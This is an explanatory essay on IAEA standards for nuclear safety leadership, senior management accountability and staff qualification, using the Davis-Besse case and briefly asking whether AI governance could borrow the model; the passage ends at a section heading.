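# IAEA standards on leadership, management and staff qualification for nuclear safety, and whether AI standards could match them

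## What the IAEA's safety standards are and how they bind

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organization in Vienna, founded in 1957 to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear energy and to check that nuclear material does not end up in weapons. It also writes safety standards. Many of these concern physical matters, such as where to site a reactor or how to ship radioactive material. A smaller group covers who in a nuclear organization is responsible for safety, what managers have to do about it, and how a power plant recruits, trains and authorizes its staff. If states wanted international standards of that kind for the companies that build advanced AI, the nuclear ones would be the natural model. How useful they would be as a model depends a good deal on who writes them, whom they bind and how long they take to change.

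### The agency's power to set standards

Article III.A.6 of the Statute, the IAEA's founding treaty, allows the agency to establish or adopt safety standards to protect health and minimize danger to life and property, in consultation with the United Nations bodies concerned. The article expressly includes standards for labour conditions, so the power extends beyond equipment.

All member states sit in the General Conference, which meets once a year, and each has one vote. The Board of Governors is smaller. The outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced member of any region not represented among the ten, and the Conference elects the other 22. The countries with the most nuclear industry therefore always have seats on the Board, which adopts the agency's more important standards. The Board also appoints the Director General, who runs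 the staff, for a four-year term with the Conference's approval.

### Three tiers, and the words "shall" and "should"

The IAEA has more than 130 safety standards, according to Russia's nuclear regulator, Rostechnadzor (2025). The IAEA's overview page, *Safety standards*, sorts them into three sets.

The IAEA's safety standards have three tiers. The top tier is the Safety Fundamentals, a short statement of the safety objective and ten principles. The IAEA catalogue gives its date of issue as 15 November 2006. Principle 3 concerns leadership and management, and everything the agency has since written on those subjects is based on it. The second tier is the Safety Requirements, which use the word "shall" and set out what an organization or a government has to achieve. The lowest tier is the Safety Guides, which use "should" and recommend ways of meeting the requirements. Requirements and guides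 are each either general, for every kind of facility, or specific to one kind, such as power plants. For this reason, IAEA (2024) lecture slides describe the guides as a matrix, in which a plant manager has to read across the general guides and down the specific ones.

The IAEA's standards on leadership show the difference between *shall* and *should*. *Leadership and Management for Safety* (2016), usually known by its series number, GSR Part 2, contains the main requirements. The first is that the licensee, starting with senior management, *shall* ensure that people and the environment are safe from the harmful effects of radiation. (A licensee holds the state's permission to run a nuclear facility; senior management means the people who direct and control an organization at the highest level.) This requirement sets a very broad objective. The August 2025 draft of the matching guide, *Leadership,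 Management and Culture for Safety*, gives more practical recommendations: senior managers *should* make a formal, documented commitment to the objective, tell staff and interested parties about it, and provide training on the radiation risks of their particular facility.

A company that does none of those things may still comply. The long-term plan for the standards, which the IAEA (2025) published after its Commission on Safety Standards approved it, allows alternative measures as long as they meet the requirement. "Should" is therefore firmer than ordinary advice, since a company that ignores the recommended way needs another way that works. The guide covers every activity that gives rise to radiation risks, including fairly small ones, and it relies on a graded approach, in which an organization applies a recommendation more or less strictly according to the risk.

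### Whom the standards bind

The word "shall" in an IAEA safety standard does not by itself make a requirement legally binding. Under the IAEA's Statute, the standards apply to the agency's own operations and to operations that use materials, services, equipment, facilities or information from the agency. They apply elsewhere only at the request of the states concerned. Article III.D also requires the agency to respect the sovereign rights of states. The *Fundamental Safety Principles*, the top tier of the standards, apply in the same way. They bind the agency in its own work and states in operations that the agency assists, while other states may adopt them "at their own discretion".

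A country that builds and runs its reactors without the IAEA's help has no duty under the Statute to follow any of the 130 standards. It can sit on the Board, vote for a standard on staff training and then leave it out of its own regulations. A plant operator there answers only to the national regulator.

The standards have more force in practice than their formal status suggests. Their main users are national regulators, and when a regulator copies a "shall" sentence into its own rules, that sentence becomes law. The long-term plan gives this practice as a reason for keeping the upper two tiers stable, because changing them too often would leave dozens of national rulebooks inconsistent with the standards. Since the standards get their force from this copying, it varies from country to country.

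### What the Convention on Nuclear Safety adds

States that want to bind themselves further can join a treaty, the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994). The IAEA's *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2017) traces the Convention to the accidents at Three Mile Island in the United States (1979) and Chernobyl in the Soviet Union (1986). Experts from interested states worked on it from 1992 to 1994, a diplomatic conference adopted it on 17 June 1994, and it entered into force on 24 October 1996. By March 2017 it had 80 parties. States can join without belonging to the IAEA. The Convention covers only land-based civil nuclear power plants and the storage and waste facilities on their sites.

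Four of its articles bear on managers and staff:

- Under Article 9, each state must ensure that prime responsibility for a plant's safety rests with the licence holder, and must take steps to see that the holder meets it.
- Article 10 is about priority to safety. The state must take steps to ensure that every organization directly involved with nuclear plants has policies that give "due priority to nuclear safety".
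- Article 11 covers resources. There must be enough money to support safety throughout a plant's life, and "sufficient numbers of qualified staff with appropriate education, training and retraining" for all safety-related work.
- Article 12 covers human factors: the state must see to it that plants take account of what people can and cannot reliably do.

These obligations are legally binding but very loose. They don't specify how many staff are sufficient or what education is appropriate, and the drafters left this open on purpose. According to the preamble, the parties commit themselves to fundamental safety principles "rather than" detailed safety standards, and the IAEA's guidelines serve only as guidance on how to reach a high level of safety. Joining the Convention therefore does not oblige a state to apply GSR Part 2 or any guide on training.

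The Convention's duties also fall on states, not directly on shift supervisors or chief executives. National law has to reach those people, so Article 7 requires each party to have national safety rules, a licensing system, inspections, and enforcement that can include revoking a licence. If a state does this badly, the other parties can question it at regular review meetings. Article 29 leaves disputes over the meaning of the text to consultation. The preamble calls the treaty an "incentive Convention", which is a fair name because it relies on states wanting to avoid looking bad to their peers.

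### How a standard is made

A new standard starts as a document preparation profile, which sets out what the standard would cover and why it is needed. If the Commission on Safety Standards accepts the profile, IAEA staff and outside consultants write a draft. Specialist committees review the draft, member states send comments, the staff revise the text and the committees review it again. The Commission then decides whether to endorse it. The Commission consists of senior officials from national regulators and meets twice a year. *Long-term strategy for IAEA safety standards adopted*, from the Swiss regulator ENSI, puts its membership at 26 countries.

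Safety Requirements go on to the Board of Governors. ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA Adopts New Facility Safety Standards* (2016) reported that in June 2016 the Board adopted new standards stressing the role of senior management. Judging by the date and subject, these were probably GSR Part 2.

For the leadership guide of 2026, the process took almost two and a half years from the first committee review to the listed publication date, not counting the time it took to write the draft. The committees first reviewed a draft of 15 December 2023, the IAEA's *Leadership, Management and Culture for Safety* (2023). According to the IAEA's *Explanatory Note Leadership, Management and Culture for Safety*, it went to the six committees for emergency preparedness, nuclear safety, radiation safety, transport, waste and nuclear security. Member states had until 29 November 2024 to comment. The staff answered the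 comments in May 2025, edited the text over the summer and were still answering further comments in November. A Swiss bookseller lists the finished guide, the IAEA's *Leadership, Management and Culture for Safety* (2026), for May 2026.

Some of that time went on small points of wording. In a table from the IAEA (2025), one commenter asked for a sentence saying that "culture for safety" and "safety culture" mean the same thing, or explaining how they differ, since the agency's glossary defines only "safety culture". That term means the shared values and conduct that give safety the attention it warrants. The staff rejected the proposal after an internal discussion. Argentina then asked for "safety culture" in the title. In a later table, the IAEA (2025) replied that newer usage favours "culture for safety" and that the guide had to match GSR Part 2. The commenters had a point, because the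 August 2025 draft uses both terms. Still, any member state could raise the matter and get a written answer, which is a large part of what the agency means by calling the standards an international consensus.

The Commission knows that the process is slow. Rostechnadzor reports that at its December 2025 meeting the Commission supported replacing two rounds of review with one and cutting review periods from 120 days to 60. The Commission also agreed to review the standards every five years. Under the long-term plan of May 2025, the decision to revise a standard should depend on the safety significance of the changes or the pace of developments, not on the standard's age. Five-yearly reviews are still compatible with the plan, because it allows a review to end in a decision to change nothing.

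Under the plan, a new topic should also have reached "a certain level of maturity" before the agency starts a guide on it. Until then, the agency should use publications that do not have the status of standards, such as Safety Reports. ENSI gives artificial intelligence as an example of a fast-moving area suited to this approach. The regulators who run the standards process seem to think it is unsuitable for a subject that is still changing quickly.

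### The line of texts

The IAEA's first guide on staffing, *Staffing of nuclear power plants and the recruitment, training and authorization* (1979), covered the education, experience, training and retraining of operating personnel, and the authorization of those whose duties directly affect safety. Its successor, *Recruitment, Qualification and Training of Personnel for Nuclear Power Plants* (2002), expanded this to all safety-related functions at every level of a plant, including those of managers and maintenance staff.

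| Year | Text | Tier | Subject | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 50-SG-O1 | Guide | Staffing and training of operating personnel | NS-G-2.8 took over the subject |
| 2002 | NS-G-2.8 | Guide | Recruitment, qualification and training of plant personnel | SSG-75 replaced it in 2022 |
| 2006 | GS-R-3 | Requirements | Management systems | GSR Part 2 replaced it in 2016 |
| 2006 | GS-G-3.1 | Guide | Applying the management system | The 2026 leadership guide replaced it |
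| 2009 | GS-G-3.5 | Guide | Management systems for nuclear installations | Still in use |
| 2016 | GSR Part 2 | Requirements | Leadership and management for safety | Still in use |
| 2022 | SSG-72 | Guide | The operating organization of a plant | Still in use |
| 2022 | SSG-75 | Guide | Recruitment, qualification and training of plant personnel | Still in use |
| 2026 | Leadership guide | Guide | How to meet GSR Part 2 | Still in use |

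The IAEA's 2002 staffing guide and its 2006 management guide, GS-G-3.1, each remained in place for about twenty years. GS-G-3.1 explained the agency's 2006 requirements, under which an organization needed a management system, meaning a documented set of policies, responsibilities and processes. In 2016 GSR Part 2 replaced those requirements and put leadership first, but the agency kept GS-G-3.1, so for ten years the general advice available to organizations was written for the previous requirements.

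The gap has not fully closed. *Safety Standards in development* (2025), a list from GRS, Germany's reactor safety organization, shows that the original plan was to merge both older management guides into the new one. But the August 2025 draft replaces only GS-G-3.1 and still refers nuclear installations to GS-G-3.5, which GRS's *IAEO Safety Standards Series* dates to October 2009.

### Who is who in a plant

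Understanding the standards requires some knowledge of how a nuclear plant is organized. Job titles differ between countries, and some plants have extra layers of management, but the line of command is much the same everywhere.

A plant runs day and night, with crews working in shifts. Field operators work among the machinery, where they open and close valves, read local instruments and report what they find. They take instructions from the control room operators, who run the reactor and the turbine from the panels. A shift supervisor commands the crew and at night is often the most senior person on the site. The shift supervisors report to an operations manager. The operations manager and the heads of maintenance, radiation protection and training report to the plant manager, who is responsible for everything on the site.

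The company above the plant manager is what the IAEA calls the operating organization, the body that runs the plant and holds prime responsibility for its safety. It is usually also the licensee. The IAEA's *The Operating Organization for Nuclear Power Plants*, or SSG-72, is the guide to setting up and maintaining one. A chief executive and a board of directors head the organization, and the owners are above them. The draft leadership guide applies even to the owners, who should actively oversee safety performance and challenge senior management on it.

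Competence, qualification and authorization are separate steps to holding one of these posts, though people mix them up in ordinary speech. *Competence* is the ability to apply skills, knowledge and attitudes to do a job to a set level. *Qualification* is a formal statement, after an assessment, that a person is competent to fill a post. *Authorization* is written permission for a named person to carry out specified duties. A control room trainee may be able to handle a failed pump, and so be competent in that task, before anyone has assessed it. After passing the assessments, the trainee is qualified but still may not operate the controls unsupervised until authorized.

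Some states call this last step certification or licensing, which can be confusing because the company needs a licence too. The Convention uses "licence" only for the company's permission to site, build, run or dismantle a plant. A personal licence covers one individual in one kind of post, and a company can hold a valid plant licence without having enough people with valid personal licences.

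## Making senior management responsible for safety

In a nuclear company, the chief executive, the plant manager and many others have some say over safety, so each can blame someone else when something goes wrong. GSR Part 2, an IAEA standard, is meant to prevent this. It is 26 pages long and contains 14 requirements, with numbered paragraphs under them. The table covers nine of the requirements. The other five concern resources, suppliers, safety culture and assessment.

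| Requirement | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The licensee, starting with senior management | Protect people and the environment from radiation |
| 2 | Managers at every level | Show leadership for safety and commitment to it |
| 3 | Senior management | Set up, apply, sustain and keep improving a management system |
| 4 | Senior management | Set goals, strategies, plans and objectives that fit the safety policy |
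| 5 | Senior management | Deal properly with interested parties, such as people who live near the plant |
| 6 | Nobody named | Bring safety, security, quality, money and other concerns into one management system, without compromising safety |
| 7 | Nobody named | Fit the management system to the level of risk (the graded approach) |
| 8 | Nobody named | Document the system, and keep the documents controlled and within reach of the people who use them |
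| 10 | Nobody named | Run processes so that the organization reaches its goals without compromising safety |

The last four do not specify who has to act, and neither do many of the detailed paragraphs below them, which start with words like "arrangements shall be established". Requirement 3 fills that gap by making senior management responsible for the management system, and therefore for whatever the system has to contain.

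Requirement 1 is directed at senior management. The IAEA's *Form for Comments DS 513* (2025), a table of comments on the draft leadership guide with the staff's answers, contains a proposal from Brazil to spell out safety responsibilities at all levels under this requirement. The staff rejected it because the whole requirement is about senior management and other parts of the guide deal with everyone else. Regulators must follow the requirements too, since the scope of the IAEA's *GSR Part 2 Leadership and Management for Safety* expressly includes the regulatory body. This matters in the Davis-Besse case below.

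### Leadership and management are different things

GSR Part 2 distinguishes management from leadership in a footnote, which the IAEA repeats in the draft guide. Management is the formal, authorized function of ensuring that the organization runs efficiently and that work follows requirements and plans and stays within its resources. Leadership means using one's own abilities to give others direction and strengthen their commitment to safety through shared goals, values and behaviour.

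A maintenance manager who approves a schedule with two days for an inspection is managing. If the same manager walks through the plant, asks a technician about a rust stain and extends the inspection because of the answer, the manager is also leading. Managing requires a formal position, but even a technician with no authority over anyone can lead in this sense. The footnote adds that managers at all levels need to be leaders for safety, and Requirement 2 makes this one of their duties.

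Paragraph 3.2 requires managers to set safety goals for their area, actively seek information on how safe it is, and develop values and expectations through their decisions, statements and actions. The draft guide adds actions that colleagues could observe. Managers should be in the workplace regularly, attend training themselves, explain their safety decisions to staff, and respond urgently when somebody reports a serious problem. They should also make sure that staff can raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

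One commenter wanted that last point balanced by a sentence on accountability for deliberate misconduct and gross negligence. The IAEA staff declined, saying the paragraph is about raising concerns, not judging misconduct. Finland asked that companies keep documented, traceable records of decisions that affect safety, arguing that organizations change over the life of a plant and later engineers may need to know why their predecessors did what they did. The IAEA accepted this request, and the guide makes it a duty of managers at all levels. It may be the most useful sentence in the chapter on leadership, since the records provide evidence of who decided what.

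### The paragraphs that constrain decisions

Under paragraph 4.1, senior management can delegate the job of coordinating the management system but "shall retain accountability" for the system. A chief executive therefore can't tell a regulator that the head of quality assurance is accountable instead. Under the draft guide, senior management is also responsible for any part of the system that outside consultants write.

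Germany wanted to go further and prohibit delegating responsibility, while still allowing companies to delegate duties to qualified people. The IAEA staff refused because they saw no need to list things that organizations should not do. This leaves some doubt, because paragraph 4.1 keeps senior management accountable for the management system but does not expressly make them accountable for each decision that people take under it. In practice, somebody below the chief executive has to run the reactor. The requirements for operating power plants (SSR-2/2) let a company delegate authority for safe operation to the plant's management as long as it provides the necessary resources and support. According to SSG-72, the IAEA guide on operating organizations, the management system should specify which powers the company has delegated.

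Paragraph 4.3 requires senior management to develop the organization's goals, strategies, plans and objectives so that other priorities don't compromise safety. Under paragraph 4.5, senior management also has to review them periodically against the safety objectives and act on any deviation. For power plants, SSR-2/2 states more bluntly that safety overrides "the demands of production and project schedules", and SSG-72 recommends that the company declare this in a public policy statement. A plant can still have an annual target for electricity output, but not one it can only meet by skipping inspections.

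Targets of this kind cause disagreements, and paragraph 4.10 requires the management system to include a way to resolve conflicts in decision making. For example, an operations manager may want to restart the reactor on Friday when the head of engineering wants another week. The paragraph doesn't specify whose view should prevail. The draft guide recommends a structured, transparent, documented and well communicated approach to conflicts within the management system, so the engineer's objection should at least be recorded.

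Paragraph 4.13 requires the company to identify changes that could have significant implications for safety, including changes to the organization itself, and to analyse them properly. Cutting the engineering department by a quarter would count, even if the equipment stays the same, and so would a series of small cuts that only matter when added together. The rules for power plants are stricter. Under SSR-2/2, the company has to do the analysis in advance and, where national regulations require it, submit the reorganization to the regulator for approval. SSG-72 recommends a written implementation plan for significant changes and monitoring during and after them.

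The strictest requirement, in paragraph 4.14, is that a company arrange an independent review before it takes a decision significant for safety. Its management system has to specify how independent the reviewers must be and what competences they need. The timing matters because a review held afterwards could assign blame but would come too late to change the decision.

China proposed that the general guide recommend safety committees to carry out reviews of this kind. The IAEA staff rejected the proposal because committees would be irrelevant to some facilities. That is fair, as a clinic with one radiation source hardly needs one. SSG-72 does recommend a safety committee for power plants. The IAEA glossary defines a safety committee as a group of experts convened by the operating organization to advise on safety, and the definition doesn't give the committee power to stop anything.

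### Do the duties reach the board?

A company's board of directors usually appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves the budget, and it often sets top managers' pay. All of these decisions can affect safety, so it matters whether "senior management" includes the board.

The IAEA's 2022 glossary defines senior management as the person or persons who "direct, control and assess an organization at the highest level", without specifying whether this includes boards. ICRPaedia's *Operating management* gives a closely related definition. ICRPaedia is the online encyclopedia of the International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations underlie most radiation rules. The examples in its definition are all executives: chief executive officer, director general, managing director and executive group.

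The IAEA's duties for senior management apply more naturally to executives, and whether they also apply to directors depends on national law. A board arguably fits the definition too, since one that approves strategy and can dismiss the chief executive does, on paper, direct and control the company at the highest level. But many boards meet only a few times a year and consist largely of outsiders, and in countries such as Germany large companies have a separate supervisory board that is not allowed to manage the business. The rest of the IAEA's texts also fit executives better, because they require senior managers to establish a management system, listen to staff and coordinate processes, which isn't how non-executive directors spend their time.

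The 2026 leadership guide addresses the level above, though in terms of owners. Its recommendation that owners oversee and challenge senior management is in paragraph 2.6 of the August 2025 draft, where the IAEA adds that they should ensure that safety has overriding priority in decisions. The final text probably keeps this. None of the comments that the IAEA staff answered in November 2025 concerned the paragraph, and the IAEA issued the guide as a general safety guide in 2026. (A bookseller's entry for the IAEA guide leaves its series number blank.)

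In the previous round, Germany had proposed replacing "owners" with "registrants and licensees" (a registrant holds a simpler kind of permission than a licensee). It argued that the ownership of a nuclear plant is complex and that one could even count taxpayers as owners. The IAEA staff replied that an owner is not the same as a taxpayer, that owners significantly affect organizations, and that the owner is often not the licensee.

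That last reason supports including owners, but it also shows how weak paragraph 2.6 is. The paragraph is meant to help organizations meet Requirement 1, which binds the registrant or licensee. If the owner is a separate company, no "shall" requirement supports the recommendation to it. The regulator can threaten a licensee with the loss of its licence, but not an owner that doesn't hold one. A state that wanted to bind owners would need to write its own law. Directors are in an even odder position, since they are neither owners nor clearly senior management. Owners presumably exercise their oversight through the board, but the paragraph doesn't mention one.

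### What SSG-72 adds at company level

SSG-72 is more concrete about the upper levels of an operating company. It makes a company "completely in charge of safety" at any plant it takes control of, which includes supervising designers, suppliers and contractors. The company has to decide which functions belong at the plant, which at headquarters and which outside. Descriptions of who does what should leave no room for improvisation, including in an accident.

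The guide recommends two kinds of check on the managers who run the plant. One is independent oversight by a group outside the normal chain of command, which verifies that the company has the staff, processes and monitoring to meet its safety goals. The group should report directly to senior management, which should give it the resources it needs, and the company should periodically evaluate how well the oversight works. The other is a safety committee, which the IAEA recommends for the plant and "where applicable" at corporate level, with outside experts who are highly experienced in running nuclear plants. SSR-2/2 adds that the people who monitor and review safety need enough independence from costs and schedules.

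All of this would help a chief executive who wants to know what is going on at the plant, but it would help much less if the chief executive is the problem. Independent overseers report only as far up as senior management, and SSG-72 does not recommend that they have direct access to the board or the owners. A board can ask for their reports, but it has to do so on its own initiative.

None of these texts sets a qualification for company directors, though some cover managers and safety reviewers. The draft leadership guide recommends that senior managers know the national rules that apply to them and that managers at all levels keep up their own training. SSG-72 recommends that companies consider attitude to safety when promoting managers. People who do independent oversight should have experience, training, skills and credibility, and paragraph 4.14 requires the company to specify the competences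 of reviewers. The IAEA has no equivalent expectation of the directors who may decide how to respond to a safety review, so under these texts a bank executive with no knowledge of reactors could chair the board of a nuclear operator.

This is defensible, because boards need people who understand finance and law, and a company with a competent chief executive and a strong safety committee may not need engineers on the board. But under paragraph 2.6, someone above senior management is expected to *challenge* it on safety, and it's hard to see how a person could do this well without knowing what to ask.

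### Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse is a single-reactor nuclear plant on Lake Erie in Ohio. In 2002 the FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC) ran it, and other companies in the FirstEnergy group owned it. The events there came 14 years before GSR Part 2, and the United States had no obligation to follow IAEA standards, so nobody broke these requirements. But the events are a good test of whether the requirements would have changed anything.

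The cooling water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. The lid of the reactor vessel, called the head, is about 17 centimetres of steel with a thin stainless lining on the inside. The control rods pass through the head in metal tubes called nozzles. If a nozzle cracks, water seeps out and leaves boric acid on top of the head, where the acid can corrode the steel under some conditions.

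Staff saw boric acid on the head during several refuelling shutdowns in the 1990s. During the spring 2000 shutdown, the deposits were rust-coloured, a sign that steel was corroding somewhere. Staff removed some of the deposits, and the company restarted the reactor without fully inspecting the metal underneath. The structure around the head made it hard to reach. Engineers had proposed cutting larger openings in it about a decade earlier, but managers had repeatedly postponed the work. Meanwhile, rust particles were clogging filters in the reactor building, and staff had to change them much more often than before.

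In August 2001, after serious nozzle cracks were found at the Oconee plant in South Carolina, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FENOC wanted to wait until its plant's next refuelling shutdown in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but the agency then agreed to let it run until 16 February 2002. In early March, workers repairing a cracked nozzle found a cavity in the head about the size of a football. The acid had eaten through the full thickness of the steel, and only the lining, less than a centimetre thick, was holding back the reactor's high-pressure water.

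The plant stayed shut for two years. In 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, then its largest ever. Of that, $5 million was for restarting the plant in 2000 without finding and stopping the leak. In January 2006 FENOC admitted that employees had given the NRC false information, and agreed to pay $28 million in a deal with federal prosecutors. Juries later convicted an engineer and an engineering manager of misleading the NRC, but no senior executive was charged.

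Two decisions matter here: restarting in 2000 with acid still on the head, and delaying the inspection in late 2001.

The strongest case for a different decision in 2000 rests on paragraph 3.2, which requires managers to actively seek information on safety. Managers at Davis-Besse had rust-coloured deposits on the most important vessel in the plant and didn't find out what was below them, which is hard to describe as actively seeking information. Requirement 10, which requires processes to be managed effectively, leads to the same result. The plant had a good procedure for boric acid corrosion but didn't carry it out. Under that procedure, staff should have removed the deposits and examined the metal. An inspector could have checked compliance with either provision by asking for a picture of the clean vessel head.

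The delay in 2001 is less clear. The regulator wanted an inspection because of possible cracks in the reactor vessel's nozzles, and postponing it looks like a decision significant for safety, so paragraph 4.14 would have required an independent review first. A competent reviewer with access to the records from 2000 might well have objected. But FENOC already had a company review board and a quality assurance department, and neither stopped the restart or the delay. Because a review depends on what the reviewers get to see, the company could have formally complied with the paragraph by sending its board a reassuring summary and receiving approval.

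Paragraphs 4.3 and 4.10 would have been even easier to satisfy. Any company can write in its safety policy that safety comes before production, and it can have a procedure for settling conflicts but still settle every one in favour of the schedule. In its own investigation, FENOC later blamed a focus on production combined with doing the minimum that the regulations required, and companies with this problem usually have good policy statements.

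Paragraph 4.13 would have had little effect at Davis-Besse because it applies to changes, and a large part of the trouble there was that managers kept postponing the access openings. Postponing them left the plant as it was, so there was no change to analyse.

Paragraph 4.1 might not have prevented the corrosion, but it could have changed who had to answer for it. The criminal cases went no higher than an engineering manager. If senior managers had been accountable for the management system, and if decisions had been traceable, as Finland later asked, investigators would at least have had a signed record of who approved each delay and why. Executives who know that such a record will exist may also think harder before they sign. It is unclear whether the owners would have challenged FENOC, as paragraph 2.6 now recommends, because they also stood to lose money from an early shutdown.

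In December 2002 the NRC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, concluded that the agency had accepted the February date in large part to reduce the financial impact on FENOC. The NRC had the legal power to close the plant and had drafted an order to do so, but it still compromised. This is a reason to think that the IAEA was right to apply GSR Part 2 to regulators.

### Can a regulator enforce duties this general?

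Critics of such requirements object that nobody can enforce a duty to "demonstrate leadership". The penalties at Davis-Besse seem to support this. The NRC fined FENOC over a leak and over incomplete and inaccurate information, and prosecutors pursued false statements. An inspector can prove a leak, but it is much harder to prove that an executive's commitment to safety was inadequate, and a company with good lawyers would contest that claim for years.

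Critics can also point to the drafting of the 2026 guide. Brazil asked for examples of how managers might involve staff in the management system, such as workshops and improvement groups. The IAEA staff found this too specific and preferred the flexibility of the existing text. They rejected several other proposals because the details would not suit all facilities. In an earlier round of comments (IAEA, 2024), they had also left detailed guidance on emergency preparedness and response to the guides on that subject.

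But the operators seem to expect regulators to pay attention to the guide's exact wording. ENISS, which represents European nuclear licensees, objected to a recommendation that managers seek the support of "all" individuals in the organization, because it was "highly likely to be over interpreted". It made a similar objection to involving "all" relevant staff in self-assessments, and it wanted corrective actions to be reviewed only where appropriate. The IAEA accepted all three objections.

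The IAEA's answer to the complaint that GSR Part 2 is vague is the graded approach in Requirement 7. The standard has to work for both a hospital department and a power plant with thousands of staff, and requirements precise enough for the plant would make no sense for the hospital. The text therefore stays general, and how strictly it applies depends on the risk. More specific documents such as SSR-2/2 and SSG-72 supply some of the detail for power plants. This explains the vagueness, but grading also leaves a loophole, because the company itself makes the initial judgement of what is "significant" for safety. In 2001 FENOC maintained that its plant was safe to run until the spring. A company that believes this could also conclude that the delay needs no special review.

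National rules work better because a regulator can turn a general duty into questions that its inspectors ask on site, and some have done so. *Safety leadership* (Shaw, 2022) describes how the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation wrote guidance for specialist inspectors who assess safety leadership. The guidance uses a model with five core behaviours of effective safety leaders. It also covers the role of senior leaders in setting safety standards and goals, and the arrangements in the management system that encourage the right behaviour. Inspectors can therefore assess specific behaviours and arrangements rather than a manager's general commitment to safety.

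Regulators can also pick out the duties that leave evidence. An inspector can check whether a reorganization went to the regulator for approval, whether an independent review came before the decision, and whether the reviewers were competent. Duties about values and commitment leave much less evidence, so a regulator will probably achieve more by using them to decide what to inspect than by trying to punish breaches of them.

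## Deciding what competence a plant needs and choosing people

An executive who is accountable for safety depends on engineers who can spot a bad weld and operators who know when to shut the reactor down. Under Requirement 9 of GSR Part 2, the IAEA standard on leadership and management, senior management must determine and provide the competences and resources the organization needs to work safely. "Resources" covers the number of people, their working environment, information, suppliers and money, so a company that has good engineers but too few of them doesn't comply.

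No nuclear company employs every specialist it needs. A plant may need a diver to inspect underwater welds for two weeks a year, and it would make little sense to keep one on the payroll. Paragraph 4.22 leaves it to senior management to decide which competences to keep or develop inside the company and which to buy. Paragraph 4.24 limits the choice by listing three that have to stay in-house:

- leadership at all levels of management
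- the ability to foster and sustain a strong safety culture
- enough expertise to understand the technical, human and organizational sides of the facility that bear on safety

A company can pay consultants to calculate how its buildings would behave in an earthquake, but someone on its own staff has to be able to understand the calculation.

### The informed customer

Requirement 11 applies the same idea to anything a plant buys that may affect safety. The company has to specify, monitor and manage these supplies, and it remains responsible for safety when it contracts work out. It therefore has to know enough to specify what it wants and judge what it gets. A footnote gives the usual name for this, "informed customer" capability. The definition of suppliers can include a parent company or another part of the same organization, so a plant that gets its safety analyses from head office needs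 people who can recognize errors in them.

Suppose a plant needs a new pump for its emergency cooling system. An informed customer works out how much water the pump must deliver, at what pressure, and how soon after a power cut it must start. It puts these figures in the contract, sends someone to watch the factory tests and checks the results. In the August 2025 draft of its leadership guide, the IAEA recommends that staff be able to do all this and show the regulator that the product meets the safety requirements. An uninformed customer might copy the specification from the manufacturer's brochure, and the pump would then pass every test because the manufacturer had in effect chosen the tests.

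This capability can erode without anybody noticing. Engineers learn to judge designs largely by producing some, so a company that outsources all its design work will probably have fewer people each year who can tell a good design from a bad one. The draft guide recommends building up core competences through contact with industry experts, professional associations, research centres and universities. Such contact helps, but it doesn't give engineers practice in producing designs themselves.

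Under SSG-75, the IAEA guide on plant staff, a contractor should give the plant documents showing its workers' training, qualification and experience of similar jobs before they start safety-related work. The plant should also make sure that these workers are medically fit for the whole period of the contract. The IAEA's *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, a draft revision of SSR-2/2 that went to member states for comment, would also require the operating company to evaluate its contractors' performance, tell them the results, and monitor whether any agreed corrections worked.

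### Planning years ahead

SSR-2/2 requires a long-term staffing plan covering the people and skills the company will need. Under SSG-75, the company should update the plan when it adds a reactor, adopts new technology or automates a task, and when the age profile of its staff changes. The IAEA singles out plants facing shutdown, where people may leave early or lose interest in the work. The draft leadership guide adds demographic and economic forecasts and coming changes in regulation to the list.

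A plant needs such a plan mainly because experience takes years to build. A shift supervisor usually needs at least four to six years of it, so if one retires in 2032, the replacement needs to be working in the industry by sometime between 2026 and 2028. SSG-75 also recommends a reasonable overlap between the person leaving and the person arriving, which means the plant pays two people for one post for a while, and a finance department may see that as waste.

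Most vacancies should offer existing staff a chance of promotion, which gives them a reason to improve, but the guide also recommends a balance with outside recruitment. Outsiders can come from design firms, research centres and conventional power plants, whose staff already know the daily routine of running a plant. If nobody suitable is available, the company can hire from schools and universities and provide specialized training.

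Staffing is harder for a country's first nuclear plant, because the country has no experienced staff to draw on. The IAEA recommends recruiting the plant manager and deputy at the start, because they have to plan the rest of the hiring. It also recommends hiring shift supervisors and senior reactor operators early, so that they can work alongside the builders, learn why the designers made particular choices, and see parts of the plant that will later have little or no access. Under the guide, time at a similar site can usually replace the time new staff need on site. A young industry such as AI couldn't use that exception as easily, because nobody anywhere has long experience with a technology that is only three years old.

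### Choosing among candidates

SSG-75 sets out five steps for selection:

1. Establish criteria for accepting, rejecting and classifying applicants, including medical criteria.
2. Obtain information about the candidates, including security information, as the regulations require.
3. Interview them.
4. Test their aptitude for the job objectively.
5. Assess them against the original criteria and decide.

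Writing the criteria before the interviews protects against the common mistake of fitting them to the person the interviewers liked. The criteria should come from the job specification and state the entry-level qualifications clearly. A group of skilled staff who know what the job involves should then recommend a candidate.

The IAEA recommends selecting candidates for their potential to develop the necessary competence, and some may need long periods of training or even further education. Besides qualifications and experience, the company should look at problem solving, emotional stability, initiative and communication. It should also consider attributes that support a good safety culture, such as a questioning attitude and a rigorous, prudent approach. Control room operators have to work as a team in an emergency, so the company should consider how likely they are to get on with one another.

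Under the guide, managers and supervisors should have appropriate attitudes to safety and "proven, conservative, safety enhancing decision making skills". *Conservative* means choosing the safer course when the evidence is unclear, such as shutting the reactor down when two instruments disagree instead of waiting to see which one is faulty. *Proven* means that the company should look for decisions the candidate has actually made, preferably ones where the safer choice cost money, instead of relying on a good interview answer.

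This is a sensible criterion, but how it is applied depends on who sits on the panel. The guide recommends staff who know the company's personnel policies, and it doesn't recommend including anyone from outside. At Davis-Besse, managers had postponed the access openings for a decade. A panel of those managers might have thought a candidate who insisted on the openings was difficult to work with.

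### Medical and psychological checks

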